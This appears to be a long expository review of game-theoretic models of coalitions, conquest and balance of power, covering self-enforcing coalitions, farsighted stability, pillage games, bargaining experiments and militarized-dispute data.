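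To see how the two forms differ, suppose states A, B and C hold 40, 35 and 25 units of a resource that also measures their military strength. Every war puts each state on one side or the other, and the side with more than half of the 100 units wins. A and B are about to attack C. If C gives A 10 units, the holdings become 50, 35 and 15, and nobody can profitably attack:

- B and C have only 50 units between them, so they cannot defeat A.
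- A could defeat either of them with the other's help, but if A gained even one unit it could then defeat its partner too. Neither B nor C will help it.

C has lost 10 units but survives. If all three states start with less than half, a threatened state always has enough to make such a transfer, because its holding and A's add up to more than 50.

Polborn and Polborn note that resource stability in Niou and Ordeshook's later model requires one state to hold exactly half of the resources. With three states, one that holds more than half can take everything. If every state has less than half, any two can defeat the third and divide the total equally, so that both gain and neither can then defeat the other. Fear of a state's further growth stops every attack only when that state has exactly half.

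Wagner objects that C's transfer works only if B has no time to respond. If B can make a counter-offer before the transfer is complete, B and C would both rather join forces against A. It may therefore be easier to predict that the victim will survive than to predict the terms.

*Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook 1990) models states that move in a specified order, with no outside authority to enforce agreements. It concludes that self-interest alone can keep every state sovereign in at least one world, though an abstract one.

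### Coalitions that would not survive their own victory

In Niou and Ordeshook's model, two allies can protect themselves from each other by dividing their gains so that they end up equally strong. They lose this protection if each actor's strength is fixed. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) studies this case, with armed members of a ruling group as one motivating example. The stronger side always wins and permanently eliminates the losers. A subgroup of the winners can then eliminate the rest. Nobody can make a binding promise about future shares, so the final survivors divide the prize in proportion to their strength.

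A winning coalition is *self-enforcing* if no winning part of it would later purge the rest. A part that is strong enough to do so will still hold back if some of its own members would be the next to go. The definition is recursive, so one starts with the smallest coalitions and works up:

- One actor alone is self-enforcing, because it has nobody to purge.
- Two actors of unequal strength are not, because the stronger one will eliminate its partner.
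- Three actors of unequal strength are self-enforcing if none is stronger than the other two combined. Any two could eliminate the third, but the weaker of the two would then lose everything.

Suppose three actors have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. In peace, the weakest receives a quarter of the prize. If it helped actor 4 eliminate actor 5 and their alliance lasted, its share would rise to 3/7. But it refuses, because actor 4 could then eliminate it and take everything. The weaker member of each of the other two pairs refuses for the same reason, so all three actors survive. Under the fixed-terms alliances described earlier, the two weakest actors formed a lasting pair with these same strengths because allies could not turn on each other.

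If a fourth actor with a strength of 10 joins, it loses everything despite being the strongest. The original three have a combined strength of 12, so they can eliminate it, and they know they will be safe from each other afterwards. The newcomer can't save itself by offering two of them an alliance against the third, because it is stronger than any two of them together and both partners would expect it to eliminate them next.

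The strongest actor does not always lose. With strengths of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the only self-enforcing group of three contains the three strongest actors, and they eliminate the weakest. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that an actor may want to give up weapons so that others will accept it as a partner. In the earlier example, the newcomer could cut its strength from 10 to 4.5. Several groups of three would then be self-enforcing, and the one with strengths of 3, 4 and 4.5 would form because it has the least total strength and so offers its members larger shares. It would eliminate the actor with strength 5, and the newcomer would receive 39% of the prize instead of nothing.

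Making it harder to win can also destroy a stable group. In the earlier example with strengths of 3, 4 and 5, suppose that winning takes more than 60% of the combined strength of everyone still in the contest. If only actors 4 and 5 remain, actor 5 has just 56% of the strength and cannot eliminate actor 4. Actor 4 therefore no longer has a reason to protect actor 3, and actors 4 and 5, with 75% of the total strength, can safely eliminate actor 3.

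Exact equality has the same effect. If all three actors are equally strong, as in Jackson and Morelli's example, two can eliminate the third and neither can then defeat the other. But if their strengths differ even slightly, the weaker member of any pair would fear being eliminated next, so the group of three survives. With nearly equal strengths, the self-enforcing group sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, while with exactly equal strengths they are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Real armies are unlikely to be so sensitive to tiny differences, and the prediction depends on the assumption that the stronger side is certain to win.

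As in Krainin's model, an actor cannot attract an ally with a better offer, because survivors share the prize in proportion to strength. Acemoglu and colleagues support this assumption with studies of coalition governments, in which parties tend to receive cabinet posts in proportion to their seats. These parties work under a constitution, so the studies are weaker evidence of how armed allies divide what they seize.

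### Looking ahead in general

Game theorists have a more general way to describe actors who consider what will follow their own move. An outcome y *farsightedly dominates* an outcome x if coalitions can move from x to y in one or more steps, and everyone who takes part in a step prefers y to the outcome that the step replaces. What the actors receive along the way does not count. A *farsighted stable set* meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions of internal and external stability, with farsighted dominance in place of ordinary dominance.

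The idea of farsighted stability goes back to Harsanyi, whose version let a coalition decide how outsiders would share what it left them. *The Farsighted Stable Set* (Ray and Vohra, 2013) removes that power, which brings the theory much closer to the core. When every coalition strictly prefers an allocation to breaking away, that allocation forms a farsighted stable set by itself. For example, if three equal actors would destroy 40% of the prize in a war, an equal division is in the core and also forms a farsighted stable set.

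Farsightedness does not protect the third actor in the majority game, where fighting destroys nothing. Ray and Vohra (2015), in *Supplement to "The Farsighted Stable Set"*, show that the symmetric stable set, in which two actors take half each and the third gets nothing, is also a farsighted stable set. The third actor cannot break up the pair alone, and neither ally has a reason to leave, because no division in the set gives anyone more than half.

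This prediction differs from that of Acemoglu and colleagues because neither ally in the majority game has any power over the other, since taking the prize always requires two actors, even after the first victory. Fear of being attacked next can restrain an ally only if defeating the third actor leaves that ally more exposed. Ray and Vohra add that the majority game can have other farsighted stable sets, so assuming that actors look ahead does not yield a single prediction here either.

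Farsighted stability also makes a questionable assumption about how actors predict each other's moves. Dutta and Vohra illustrate this with two actors who each get 1 under the present arrangement. If actor 1 gives it up, actor 2 can choose between an outcome worth 10 to each of them and one worth 20 to itself and nothing to actor 1. Actor 2 will choose the 20, so actor 1 should stay put. But the farsighted stable set excludes the present arrangement, because one path leads to the outcome where actor 1 gets 10.

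Michael Chwe's *largest consistent set*, from 1994, has the opposite fault. It treats an outcome as potentially stable if every departure from it might end badly for someone who took part. In Dutta and Vohra's example, that correctly keeps actor 1 where it is. But if actor 2 would receive 20 by leaving actor 1 with 10, and only 10 by leaving it with nothing, actor 1 has no reason to fear betrayal. Chwe's set still includes the present arrangement, because it does not take into account which option actor 2 would prefer when the time came to choose.

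Dutta and Vohra therefore require all the actors to share one expectation about what follows each situation and to choose their best available move. A stronger version of this requirement also lets any member of a coalition abandon the planned move if that member can do better with someone else. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the stronger version predicts the same ruling coalition.

The shared expectation leaves the equal splits in the majority game unchanged, but it changes the result more when one actor has a veto. In the earlier example with strengths of 5, 3 and 2, actor 1 needs one ally, and the only division in the core gives actor 1 everything. Farsighted stable sets give the other two a share, because they can jointly withdraw and create a deadlock in which nobody receives anything. In one such set, actor 1 always gets 0.6 and the others can split the remaining 0.4 in any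 way.

However, that set requires the actors to expect different agreements after the same deadlock, depending on how they reached it. When the actors share a single expectation, Dutta and Vohra find a set of only three divisions: (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2). In all these results, the weaker actors have bargaining power because actor 1 loses the prize during a deadlock, but an army that already occupied the territory might keep it.

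Ray and Vohra (2019) argue in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set* that requiring coalitions to make their best moves does not change the prediction for farsighted stable sets with certain reasonable properties. In *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited*, Newton (2020) gives a counterexample to a lemma in their proof and an extra condition that repairs it.

### When the fear is too weak

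If two allies can bind themselves to spare each other, the weaker one no longer needs the third actor's protection. If three actors have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, the two weakest could sign a contract to divide the prize in proportion to their strength, and both would gain by eliminating the strongest. Wagner concludes that the system may become less stable when states are better able to make binding agreements. He faults William Riker's *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) for implicitly assuming that coalition agreements are enforceable.

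Allies may not need a contract if they are evenly matched and a war between them would be destructive. Suppose the odds of winning follow the square of strength, and every war destroys a tenth of what remains of the prize. Actors 4 and 5 would defeat actor 3 with probability 0.9. After the losses from that war, they could expect 36% and 45% of the original prize, compared with 33% and 42% in peace. Actor 5 would then have a 61% chance of defeating actor 4, but attacking would give it an expected 55% of what is left, less than the 56% it already holds. Actor 5 therefore has no reason to attack actor 4, and the two can attack actor 3 without fearing each other.

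More destructive wars can even lead to an attack that wouldn't happen if wars destroyed less. Suppose three actors have strengths of 2, 5 and 6, and the stronger side always wins. If war destroys nothing, actor 2 won't help actor 5 attack actor 6, because actor 5 would eliminate it next. If every war destroys 40% of what remains, actor 5 would lose more by fighting a second war than it would gain by taking actor 2's share. Actor 2 can then expect 17% of the original prize if it joins the attack, compared with 15% in peace. The first attack stops being worthwhile only when war destroys about half of the prize.

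Patience matters because betrayal takes time. Suppose the prize yields a yearly income, and the weakest of the actors with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 can join actor 4 against actor 5. It would receive 3/7 of the income until actor 4 turned on it, instead of a quarter forever. If income a year from now is worth δ times as much as income today, and the betrayal comes after T years, the weakest actor gains by joining when

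δ^T < 5/12.

If actor 4 turns on it after one year, δ has to be below 0.42, which is extreme impatience. If the alliance lasts ten years, a δ below about 0.92 is enough. A general who expects to die or retire before the betrayal would have even less to fear. The definition of farsighted dominance leaves out this temptation because it depends only on the final outcome.

The argument is also weaker when the outcome of war is uncertain, because the weaker ally might win the second fight. Polborn and Polborn keep the structure used by Acemoglu and colleagues but make the odds of victory depend on relative strength raised to a power, α. If α is 2, as in the square law, and war destroys nothing, actors 4 and 5 will attack actor 3 even if they are sure to fight each other afterwards. Actor 4 has a 90% chance of surviving the first war and a 39% chance of winning the next, so it has a 35% chance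 of taking the whole prize, which is slightly better than keeping its peacetime third.

Actors of nearly equal strength are the most tempted to attack. If all three are equally strong and α is 2, two allies have a 0.8 chance of defeating the other actor and then an even chance against each other. Each ally therefore expects 40% of the prize, compared with about 33% in peace. Acemoglu and colleagues find that slightly unequal groups of three are safe. But when the outcomes of wars are uncertain, the weaker ally's disadvantage in the second war is too small to deter it from attacking.

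As α rises, strength becomes more decisive, and the weaker ally in a pair has more reason to refuse. But Polborn and Polborn also let one actor start a war without waiting for its partner to agree. With strengths of 3, 4 and 5 again and α equal to 4, suppose actor 4 attacks actor 5. Actor 3 then has about a 15% chance of ending up with the prize if it stands aside and 19% if it joins actor 4. It would have rejected an alliance beforehand because it preferred its quarter share in peace, but once the war has started it joins. This gives actor 4 a 60% chance of the whole prize, so it gains by attacking.

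Polborn and Polborn find that for most values of α, no distribution of power among three actors is stable. A distribution can be stable only if all three differ substantially in strength and α is intermediate. Their model does not let threatened actors make concessions, so it may overstate how often such groups would fight.

The Soviet leadership went through successive alliances and betrayals after Lenin's death in 1924. Stalin joined Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky, then broke with them and expelled them with the help of Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky. By 1930, he had removed those three as well. Rome's Second Triumvirate broke up in a similar way. Octavian moved against Lepidus, the weakest of the three, in 36 BC while Mark Antony did not intervene, and later defeated Antony.

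These cases show that the risk of betrayal did not always stop politicians from helping a dangerous partner or standing aside for one. They do not show whether Kamenev or Antony foresaw the danger and accepted it, or did not foresee it.

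## What changes when holding the prize makes an actor stronger?

A province can supply soldiers and taxes, so an actor that seizes one may be harder to attack afterwards. The earlier thresholds for costly wars assumed that a larger share of the prize adds nothing to an actor's strength. *Pillage and property* (Jordan 2006) introduced *pillage games*, a class of models in which it can add strength. They represent the kind of anarchy Thomas Hobbes described, where any coalition can rob any weaker one at no cost and with certainty. If three equal actors contest a prize that at least doubles its owner's strength, the core is no longer empty, but it contains only divisions that give everything to one actor.

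### Who can rob whom

A *power function* gives the strength of every coalition under every allocation. *Strictly monotonic multidimensional sequences and stable sets in pillage games* (2010) lists the three conditions it has to meet:

- Adding members never makes a coalition weaker.
- If some members become richer and none becomes poorer, the coalition does not become weaker.
- If every member becomes richer, the coalition becomes stronger.

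One allocation can replace another if the actors who would gain are together stronger than those who would lose, given what everyone holds before the change. Actors whose shares would stay the same stay out. If strength equals wealth and the allocation is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), actor 2 can take everything from actor 3, because 0.3 is more than 0.2 and actor 1's share would not change.

In a pillage game, the amount two actors can take depends on how much they already hold and on who would resist. A coalition therefore has no fixed worth, so the Bondareva–Shapley test does not apply, although the definition of the core is unchanged.

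### When the prize secures its owner

In the power function that Jordan calls *strength in numbers*, each actor's strength is a basic amount, v, plus its share of the prize, and a coalition's strength is the sum of its members' strengths. If actor 1 owns the whole prize, its strength is 1 + v, and the other two have a combined strength of 2v. They can rob actor 1 if 2v is greater than 1 + v, that is, if v is greater than 1. Otherwise, actor 1 is secure.

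At the threshold of v = 1, owning the prize adds 1 to an actor's strength, which doubles it. The threshold rises with the number of actors. Among n actors, an owner is secure only if the prize adds at least n − 2 times an actor's basic strength, which is three times with five actors and eight times with ten.

Once an actor's share of the prize exceeds (1 + v)/2, it is stronger than the other two together and can take the rest. This threshold is 75% if v is 0.5 and 60% if v is 0.2.

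An equal division is still vulnerable. When each actor holds a third of the prize, any two together are exactly twice as strong as the third, whatever v is, and can rob it. If the prize confers enough strength, the instability of the majority game gives way to domination by one actor, which could be any of the three.

Rowat and Kerber prove a more general result for three or more interchangeable actors. If the core is not empty, it includes every division in which one actor owns the whole prize. In any core division, an actor with a share must be at least as strong as all the others combined, because otherwise they could gain by taking its share and dividing it among themselves. An actor that can resist the others with part of the prize can also resist them when it has all of it and they have nothing.

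The core can also contain equal divisions, but only under unusual power functions. Under what Rowat and Kerber call the champion function, a coalition is only as strong as its richest member. Two actors who each hold a third of the prize are no stronger together than one alone, so an equal division among all three is stable.

### Three power functions compared

Jordan's *wealth is power* function is the case where v is zero, so a coalition's strength is simply its total wealth. His third function borrows the Cobb–Douglas formula that economists use for production. A coalition with m members and total wealth w has a strength of

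m^α × w^(1 − α), where α is between 0 and 1.

If α is ½, two actors who together hold a quarter of the prize are as strong as one actor who holds half. A coalition that holds none of the prize has no strength, however many members it has, so an actor who holds all of it is always secure.

The table shows the results for three actors. Each allocation stands for all the versions that assign the same shares to different actors.

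| Power function | Core | Stable set |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth is power | (1, 0, 0) and (½, ½, 0) | The core and (½, ¼, ¼) |
| Strength in numbers, v between 0 and 1 | (1, 0, 0) | None exists |
| Strength in numbers, v = 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) and (½, ½, 0) |
| Strength in numbers, v above 1 | Empty | (½, ½, 0) |
| Cobb–Douglas | (1, 0, 0) | None exists |

When wealth is the only source of power, the stable set includes a division that leaves all three actors with something, such as (½, ¼, ¼). Actors 1 and 2 could together rob actor 3, but if actor 1 gained anything, it would hold more than half and could then take everything from actor 2. Actor 2 cannot rob actor 3 on its own, because they are equally strong. *Majority rule with dollar voting* (Jordan 2003) describes such a set as a model of a balance of power that arises from the distribution of wealth itself.

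Niou and Ordeshook also found that a state with exactly half the resources can make the others secure, but in their example the other two states held 35 and 15 units. In Jordan's pillage game, the actor with 35 would rob the actor with 15, and the strongest actor would not intervene. The outcomes differ because every state took a side in Niou and Ordeshook's example, while unaffected actors stay out of a pillage game.

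### When wealth adds only a little strength

If v is above 1, holding the prize helps an actor but does not make it secure, and the core stays empty. Rowat and Kerber prove that every three-actor pillage game with interchangeable actors and an empty core has the same dominance relation, in which two actors always defeat one and the richer actor wins when one faces another. The exact amount of strength that wealth adds therefore makes no difference in these games.

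*Stable sets in majority pillage games* (Jordan and Obadia, 2015) shows that this case has only one stable set, which consists of the divisions in which two actors take half each. The discriminatory sets, which fix one actor's share, are stable in the classic majority game but not here. If actor 3's share is fixed at 0.1, for example, actor 1 can move from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.9, 0, 0.1) because its wealth makes it stronger than actor 2, so the set is not internally stable. Even a slight advantage from wealth eliminates all such sets, but it does not determine which two actors will share the prize.

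For larger groups, Jordan and Obadia look for stable sets that treat all the actors alike. There is exactly one when the number of actors is odd, and none when it is even and at least four.

### Why there may be no stable set

No stable set exists when v lies between 0 and 1. Suppose v is 0.5. If actor 1 holds exactly 0.75, it is as strong as the other two together, so neither side can rob the other. But the richer of actors 2 and 3 can still rob the poorer. From (0.75, 0.15, 0.10), actor 2 can rob actor 3 to reach (0.75, 0.20, 0.05), then (0.75, 0.24, 0.01), and so on.

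If actor 2 moves to (0.75, 0.25, 0), actor 3 has nothing left to lose and stops resisting actor 1. Actor 1 then has a strength of 1.25 against actor 2's 0.75 and takes everything. The last allocation in the sequence therefore cannot belong to a stable set, and every earlier one is displaced by one closer to the end. Actor 2 does best by leaving actor 3 the smallest possible amount above zero, but no such amount exists.

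This depends on strength rising linearly with wealth. Suppose instead that an actor's strength is v plus the square root of its share, so that each further gain in wealth adds less strength. With v still at 0.5, Rowat and Kerber's formula gives a stable set that contains sole ownership and, approximately, the divisions (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.475, 0.475, 0.05), as well as the same divisions with the actors swapped.

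Two rivals are now stronger together when they hold equal shares than when one of them holds the same total alone. Actor 1 therefore needs a share of 0.90 to match them when they are equal, but only 0.83 when one of them has nothing. From (0.83, 0.17, 0), actors 1 and 3 can both gain by taking from actor 2 to reach (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), so the sequence no longer leads towards an end point that collapses.

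Rowat and Kerber also find that, under three assumptions, a pillage game among three actors has at most one stable set, with at most 15 allocations. The assumptions are that the actors are interchangeable, that strength changes continuously with wealth, and that an actor with any strength of its own strengthens every coalition it joins. In three of the 15 allocations, one actor holds the whole prize, and in the rest at least two actors hold something.

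### Actors with different strengths

Real rivals are rarely equally strong. In *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023) let each actor have its own basic strength. An actor who holds the whole prize is secure if its basic strength plus the strength the prize adds is at least the combined basic strength of all the others. For actors with basic strengths of 5, 4 and 3, this condition gives the following results.

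| Strength that the whole prize adds | Who could own all of it securely |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Nobody |
| At least 2 but less than 4 | Only the actor with strength 5 |
| At least 4 but less than 6 | The actor with strength 5 or the one with strength 4 |
| 6 or more | Any of the three |

The core shows which actors could keep the prize once they had it, but not which one will acquire it. If the prize adds 6 to its holder's strength, even the weakest actor can keep it if that actor is the first to take it.

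For three actors, Kerber and colleagues find eight possible types of core, including the empty one. The largest core has six allocations and occurs only when all strength comes from wealth. In three of these allocations one actor holds everything, and in the other three two actors split the prize equally. No core contains an allocation that gives all three actors a share.

Two actors can share the prize securely only if the third has no basic strength and the two are equally strong after the division. The actor with more basic strength must therefore hold less of the prize. If actor 1 has a basic strength of 0.5, the others have none and holding the whole prize adds 1, the secure split between actors 1 and 2 is (0.25, 0.75, 0). Both then have a strength of 0.75, so neither can rob the other.

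When the core is empty, small differences in strength do not change the stable set, which still gives two actors half the prize each. The stable set disappears when the strongest actor's advantage over the weakest exceeds half the strength that the prize adds, because the strongest can then take the weakest's half without help. Kerber and colleagues call the non-existence of stable sets "pervasive". They suggest that nonlinear power functions, such as the square-root example, may be better for testing the theory on real cases.

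A prize that adds strength can also keep an alliance from ending in betrayal. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, actors with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 all survive because the weaker partner in any pair would fear being eliminated by the stronger. If the prize added 4 units of strength, divided according to each actor's share, actors 3 and 4 could eliminate actor 5 and give actor 3 a share of 0.625 and actor 4 the rest. Both would then have a strength of 5.5, so neither could eliminate the other, and each would have a larger share than in peace. *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, a dissertation on coalitions whose members gain power from their shares, finds that self-enforcement can fail unless one restricts the actors' power or the coalitions they can form.

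### Coalitions whose power is fixed

Piccione and Razin (2009), in *Coalition formation under power relations*, study a society in which winning does not make anyone stronger and people care only about their rank. Everyone in a stronger coalition ranks above everyone in a weaker one, and within a coalition, stronger individuals rank higher.

In one example, seven members of nearly equal strength are numbered from strongest to weakest, and a larger coalition always defeats a smaller one. They form three coalitions, {1, 3, 5, 7}, {2, 6} and {4}. Members 3, 5 and 7 could expel member 1 and each move up one rank, so this arrangement is not in the core. The core is empty for any society of seven or more such members. Piccione and Razin take this result from an unpublished paper by Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein.

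The arrangement can still last, because if members 3, 5 and 7 expelled member 1, then members 1, 2, 4 and 6 could form a larger coalition and push 3, 5 and 7 into the bottom three ranks. Piccione and Razin call an arrangement a *stable social order* if no group can profitably break away without provoking this kind of lasting retaliation, and they prove that at least one always exists. Their proof assumes that the group that broke away takes no part in the immediate response, so it cannot buy off the members about to retaliate.

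Retaliation is possible because success does not make members 3, 5 and 7 any stronger. When the prize makes its holders stronger, a successful coalition may become too strong to retaliate against. In the strength-in-numbers game with v at 0.5, an actor who reaches a share of 80% can defeat both of the others at once, so angering both no longer puts it at risk.

### Costs and uncertain victories

Rowat and Kerber argue that costless pillage is a reasonable assumption when everyone knows who is stronger, because the weaker side gives in. Their example is merchant ships that surrendered to pirates without a fight. Pillage games are therefore better suited to modeling coercion than war, and they cannot predict when a battle will occur.

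Whether holding the prize makes an actor stronger also affects which divisions are stable. Even if it does, an equal division would be stable, as in the majority game, if an attack destroyed more than a third of the prize. But destruction would not protect a sole owner whom the others could defeat, because the others hold nothing and would gain whatever survived.

When fights have uncertain outcomes and conquest makes the winner stronger, small early successes can be important. In *The Strategy of Conquest*, Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch (2017) model wars between neighboring kingdoms in which resources affect the chances of victory and the winner takes the loser's resources. In the 2021 version, they find that when there are many kingdoms, they fight incessantly. The eventual winner grows slowly and uncertainly at first, then rapidly until it runs out of territory connected to its own.

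The link between wealth and power can also prevent changes that would make everyone richer. *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (Jordan, 2009) gives the example of land reform. Suppose one owner's land produces 1, and dividing it among several farmers would raise output to 1.3. The owner would agree if paid 1.1. But once the farmers had the land, the owner might be too weak to make them pay, and would therefore refuse the reform.

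## What do experiments and the historical record show?

When people play the three-player majority game for money, two of them usually leave the third with nothing, and the pairs keep changing. These experiments support the theory that coalitions are unstable, but they are weak evidence about war, because an excluded player cannot fight for a share. Evidence from real states is more relevant but harder to interpret, since nobody knows what each coalition could have won.

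### Dividing money by majority

*The dynamics of coalition formation* (Tremewan and Vanberg, 2015) reports an experiment in which 72 people in Vienna played the game by computer in groups of three. Each second, a group received 12 points if at least two of its members had selected the same division. Anyone could propose or accept a division at any moment. A game ended only when the group had spent 30 seconds in agreement, so delay did not reduce the points players could earn. The players could not talk, and each played 20 games in changing groups. The table covers the last ten games.

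| Division of the 12 points | Share of the time | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| 4 each | 20% | 6.3 seconds |
| 6 each for two players | 31% | 2.0 seconds |
| Unequal, between two players | 35% | 1.6 seconds |
| Unequal, among all three | 14% | 1.4 seconds |

Pairs excluded the third player about two-thirds of the time, up from 46% in the first ten games. Most pairs were short-lived. Two players who were sharing equally had only a 52% chance of still doing so a second later. When they stopped, 58% of the changes paired one of them with the excluded player. When a pair was sharing unequally, the most common change was for the excluded player to join the partner with the smaller share. This is the cycle of offers and counter-offers described earlier, and most of the players' choices fit it. In the later games, 87% of proposals gave the proposer at least as much as the previous division.

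The equal three-way division fits the theory less well. Any two players could each have raised their income from 4 points a second to 6 by dropping the third, yet this division lasted three times as long as an equal division between two players. The difference appeared in seven of Tremewan and Vanberg's eight separate sets of participants.

Players probably chose equal thirds partly out of fairness, since people who scored higher on agreeableness in a personality test chose that split more often. Caution probably also played a part, since people who described themselves as unwilling to take risks favored it too. A player who moves in and out of pairs as often as everyone else will average 4 points a second anyway, so breaking up a three-way agreement may add risk without adding income.

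Tremewan and Vanberg also estimated what each two-way split was worth in the long run. A larger share was worth more, except that holding 11 of the 12 points was slightly worse than holding 10, presumably because a partner with only one point soon leaves.

Exclusion was more common when the first agreement ended the game. In *Equal division among the few* (Funaki, Sol and Willinger, 2021), three players could share 300 points or two could share 260. The three possible pairs are worth 780 points in total, more than twice 300, so the core is empty. A randomly chosen player proposed a coalition and a division, and if a member refused, another player made the next proposal. More than 86% of the 720 games ended with a two-player coalition. Equal splits were the most common division, and they became more common with practice.

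Each of these pairs wasted 40 of the 300 points that all three could have shared, or 13%. Two partners who split the remaining 260 points equally received 130 each, compared with 100 each in an equal three-way split. The situation resembles a war that two actors are sure to win with modest losses. The 13% loss is well below the one-third that would make an equal three-way division stable.

In a second version of the experiment, every player received an extra 100 points regardless of the outcome. In theory this should make no difference, but the share of agreements made by pairs rose from 78% to 95%. Funaki and colleagues think players felt less guilty about excluding someone who would still receive something. If so, part of the restraint in the first version came from concern for the excluded player, which may be much weaker among states at war.

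### Proposers, partners and talk

The largest collection of evidence concerns Baron and Ferejohn's game, in which a randomly chosen player proposes a division and the others vote. *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2020) pooled experiments published up to 2018, excluding those that gave players unequal bargaining power. About 62% of proposals gave a meaningful share only to the minimum number of players needed to win. Groups accepted 85% of proposals in the first round, so an empty core did not prevent quick agreement.

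In groups of three that could not communicate, proposers asked for about half the money on average, much less than the 67% to 83% that the standard solution predicts, depending on the cost of delay. Changing that cost had no clear effect on what they asked for. Some proposals divided the money among all three players, so the average does not show that every pair split it equally. Together with the equal two-way splits in the other two experiments, though, it suggests that partners often expect close to half, as in the symmetric stable set.

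Players also held grudges, which the standard solution rules out. After a group of three rejected a proposal, the other two players offered its proposer 17% of the money on average and offered each other 32%. A proposer who expects this has a reason to claim less.

In groups of three, allowing players to talk made proposals that excluded one player about 33 percentage points more likely and raised the proposer's average share to 61%. Baranski and Morton cite chat records in which proposers played the voters off against each other and voters asked the proposer to leave someone else out. Talking helps two players coordinate against a third at least as easily as it helps all three compromise.

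### Does an empty core make a difference?

The core was empty in all of these games, so they cannot show whether players would have behaved differently if a stable division had existed. *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining* (Shinoda and Funaki, 2025) compared games with and without a core. Three students could make, accept or reject offers in any order, and in some sessions they could also message the whole group.

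In one of the games, all three players together were worth 120 and the pairs were worth 90, 70 and 50. The pairs' total of 210 is below 240, which is twice 120, so stable divisions exist, such as (65, 30, 25). If the pairs had been worth 100, 80 and 70, their total would have been 250 and the core would have been empty.

All three players agreed much more often when the core was not empty, and the divisions they chose were then often in the core. Shinoda and Funaki also tested a looser standard that counts only the threats of coalitions that would divide their worth equally. When a division failed to meet even this standard, the players had usually overlooked what the weakest pair could gain.

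This is the most direct evidence that the core matters to real bargainers, but it does not show a sharp change at the point where the core becomes empty. Emptying the core means raising the value of pairs relative to the whole group, which by itself makes leaving someone out more tempting.

People can also fail to find a stable arrangement when one exists. *Humans and the core partition* (Collins and Etemadidavan, 2022) studied games in which left and right gloves are valuable only as a pair. The human players ended up in a coalition consistent with the core in about 42% of 62 games.

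But all three players can also cooperate when the rules encourage it. In the repeated game described in *The agencies method for coalition formation in experimental games* (Nash, Nagel and colleagues, 2012), players could hand their bargaining power to another player, who then divided the proceeds. This made efficient agreements more common, and the players' earnings over all the rounds were nearly equal. Repetition probably helped, because a player who took too much in one round could lose the others' support in the next.

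### Who gets left out

The symmetric stable set predicts that two actors will share the prize but not which two. In experiments with unequal players, the strongest player is often left out. *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation* (Wissink, van Beest and colleagues, 2021) found this pattern in a laboratory and on two online platforms. Strong players asked for larger shares, as weak players expected, so the weak players often tried to ally with each other from the start.

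The pattern is surprising because the extra strength may have no practical value. *Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation* (Cantiani, van Beest and Erle, 2025) uses a game in which three transport companies have 4, 3 and 2 tons of freight and need at least 5 tons between them to win a bonus. Any two can win it. If every pair were equally likely, the largest company would be in two-thirds of winning coalitions. In a pilot with 47 groups, it was in only 34% when its player had been told to concentrate on their own perspective, and in 55% when the player had been told to consider the others' views. Two larger experiments did not confirm that this advice made the player more successful.

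These results give some support to models in which an ally's strength determines its share. They also suggest that the terms are not completely fixed, since a strong player could become a more attractive partner by asking for less.

A promise to take less may not be enough if the partner can break it later. *Too Big to Prevail* reports an experiment in which players could ask to renegotiate the division after a coalition had formed. As the paper's theory predicted, being too strong could hurt a player. The risk of renegotiation resembles the fear that restrains a weak ally in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, although a player who loses a renegotiation loses only money.

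Even a shared taste in art can affect who joins whom. Tremewan (2010), in *Group Identity and Coalition Formation*, grouped people by which paintings they preferred and then had them play the majority game. When two players came from one group and the third from another, the two more often shared the money between themselves, and the third earned significantly less. Shared religion or ideology might also help states choose partners, even if it has nothing to do with the prize.

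### When allies turn on each other

Other experiments include a fight as well as a division. Allied players first compete against an outside opponent, and if they win, they may have to compete with each other for the reward. In *Brothers in Arms*, Ke, Konrad and Morath found that allies contributed more to the joint effort than self-interest would predict, but this solidarity could disappear as soon as the opponent was gone. In the 2013 journal version, they report that former allies fought each other even harder than strangers did. The allies anticipated this, which made them less able to mobilize a joint effort against the opponent.

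In Ke, Konrad and Morath's *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (2015), victorious allies were more likely to fight each other if sharing peacefully would have given them unequal amounts. Expecting such a fight also made the alliance less likely to win. Allies could declare that they would not attack each other, but these non-binding declarations did not make peace more likely.

The Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* concludes that allies should agree on how to divide the prize before they fight. That would be good advice for two actors who face an unavoidable enemy, but if they are deciding whether to rob a third actor, agreeing in advance makes the robbery more attractive.

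These experiments support the idea that victorious allies are dangerous to each other. They do not test whether this danger prevents the first attack, because the players begin with an alliance and an opponent instead of choosing whether to have either.

### Do disputes with more participants become wars more often?

In the majority experiments, the computer carried out whatever two players agreed to, and the third could respond only by making another offer. An excluded state can fight, and the others may prefer making concessions to fighting it. Testing whether unstable coalitions cause wars therefore requires evidence from the historical record.

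Gallop reports figures from a data set of militarized disputes, in which states threaten, display or use force against each other. About 2% of disputes between two states became wars, compared with about 15% of those with more than two participants and about 10% of those with exactly three.

These large differences do not show that a third participant makes war more likely, because wars attract other states, which may have promised to help an ally or see a chance to gain. Suppose that 1,000 disputes each begin between two states and that 46 become wars for reasons unrelated to any other state. Other states then join 30 of the wars and 170 of the other disputes. Wars make up 15% of the 200 disputes that end up with more than two participants, but only 2% of the remaining 800. These invented numbers reproduce Gallop's main comparison exactly, although no third state has caused a war.

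Serious disputes may also involve more states from the beginning. A quarrel over control of a continent concerns more governments than a quarrel over fishing rights, and it might be more likely to lead to war even if only two of them took part. A better test would compare equally serious disputes that differ in how many states were involved before the fighting started.

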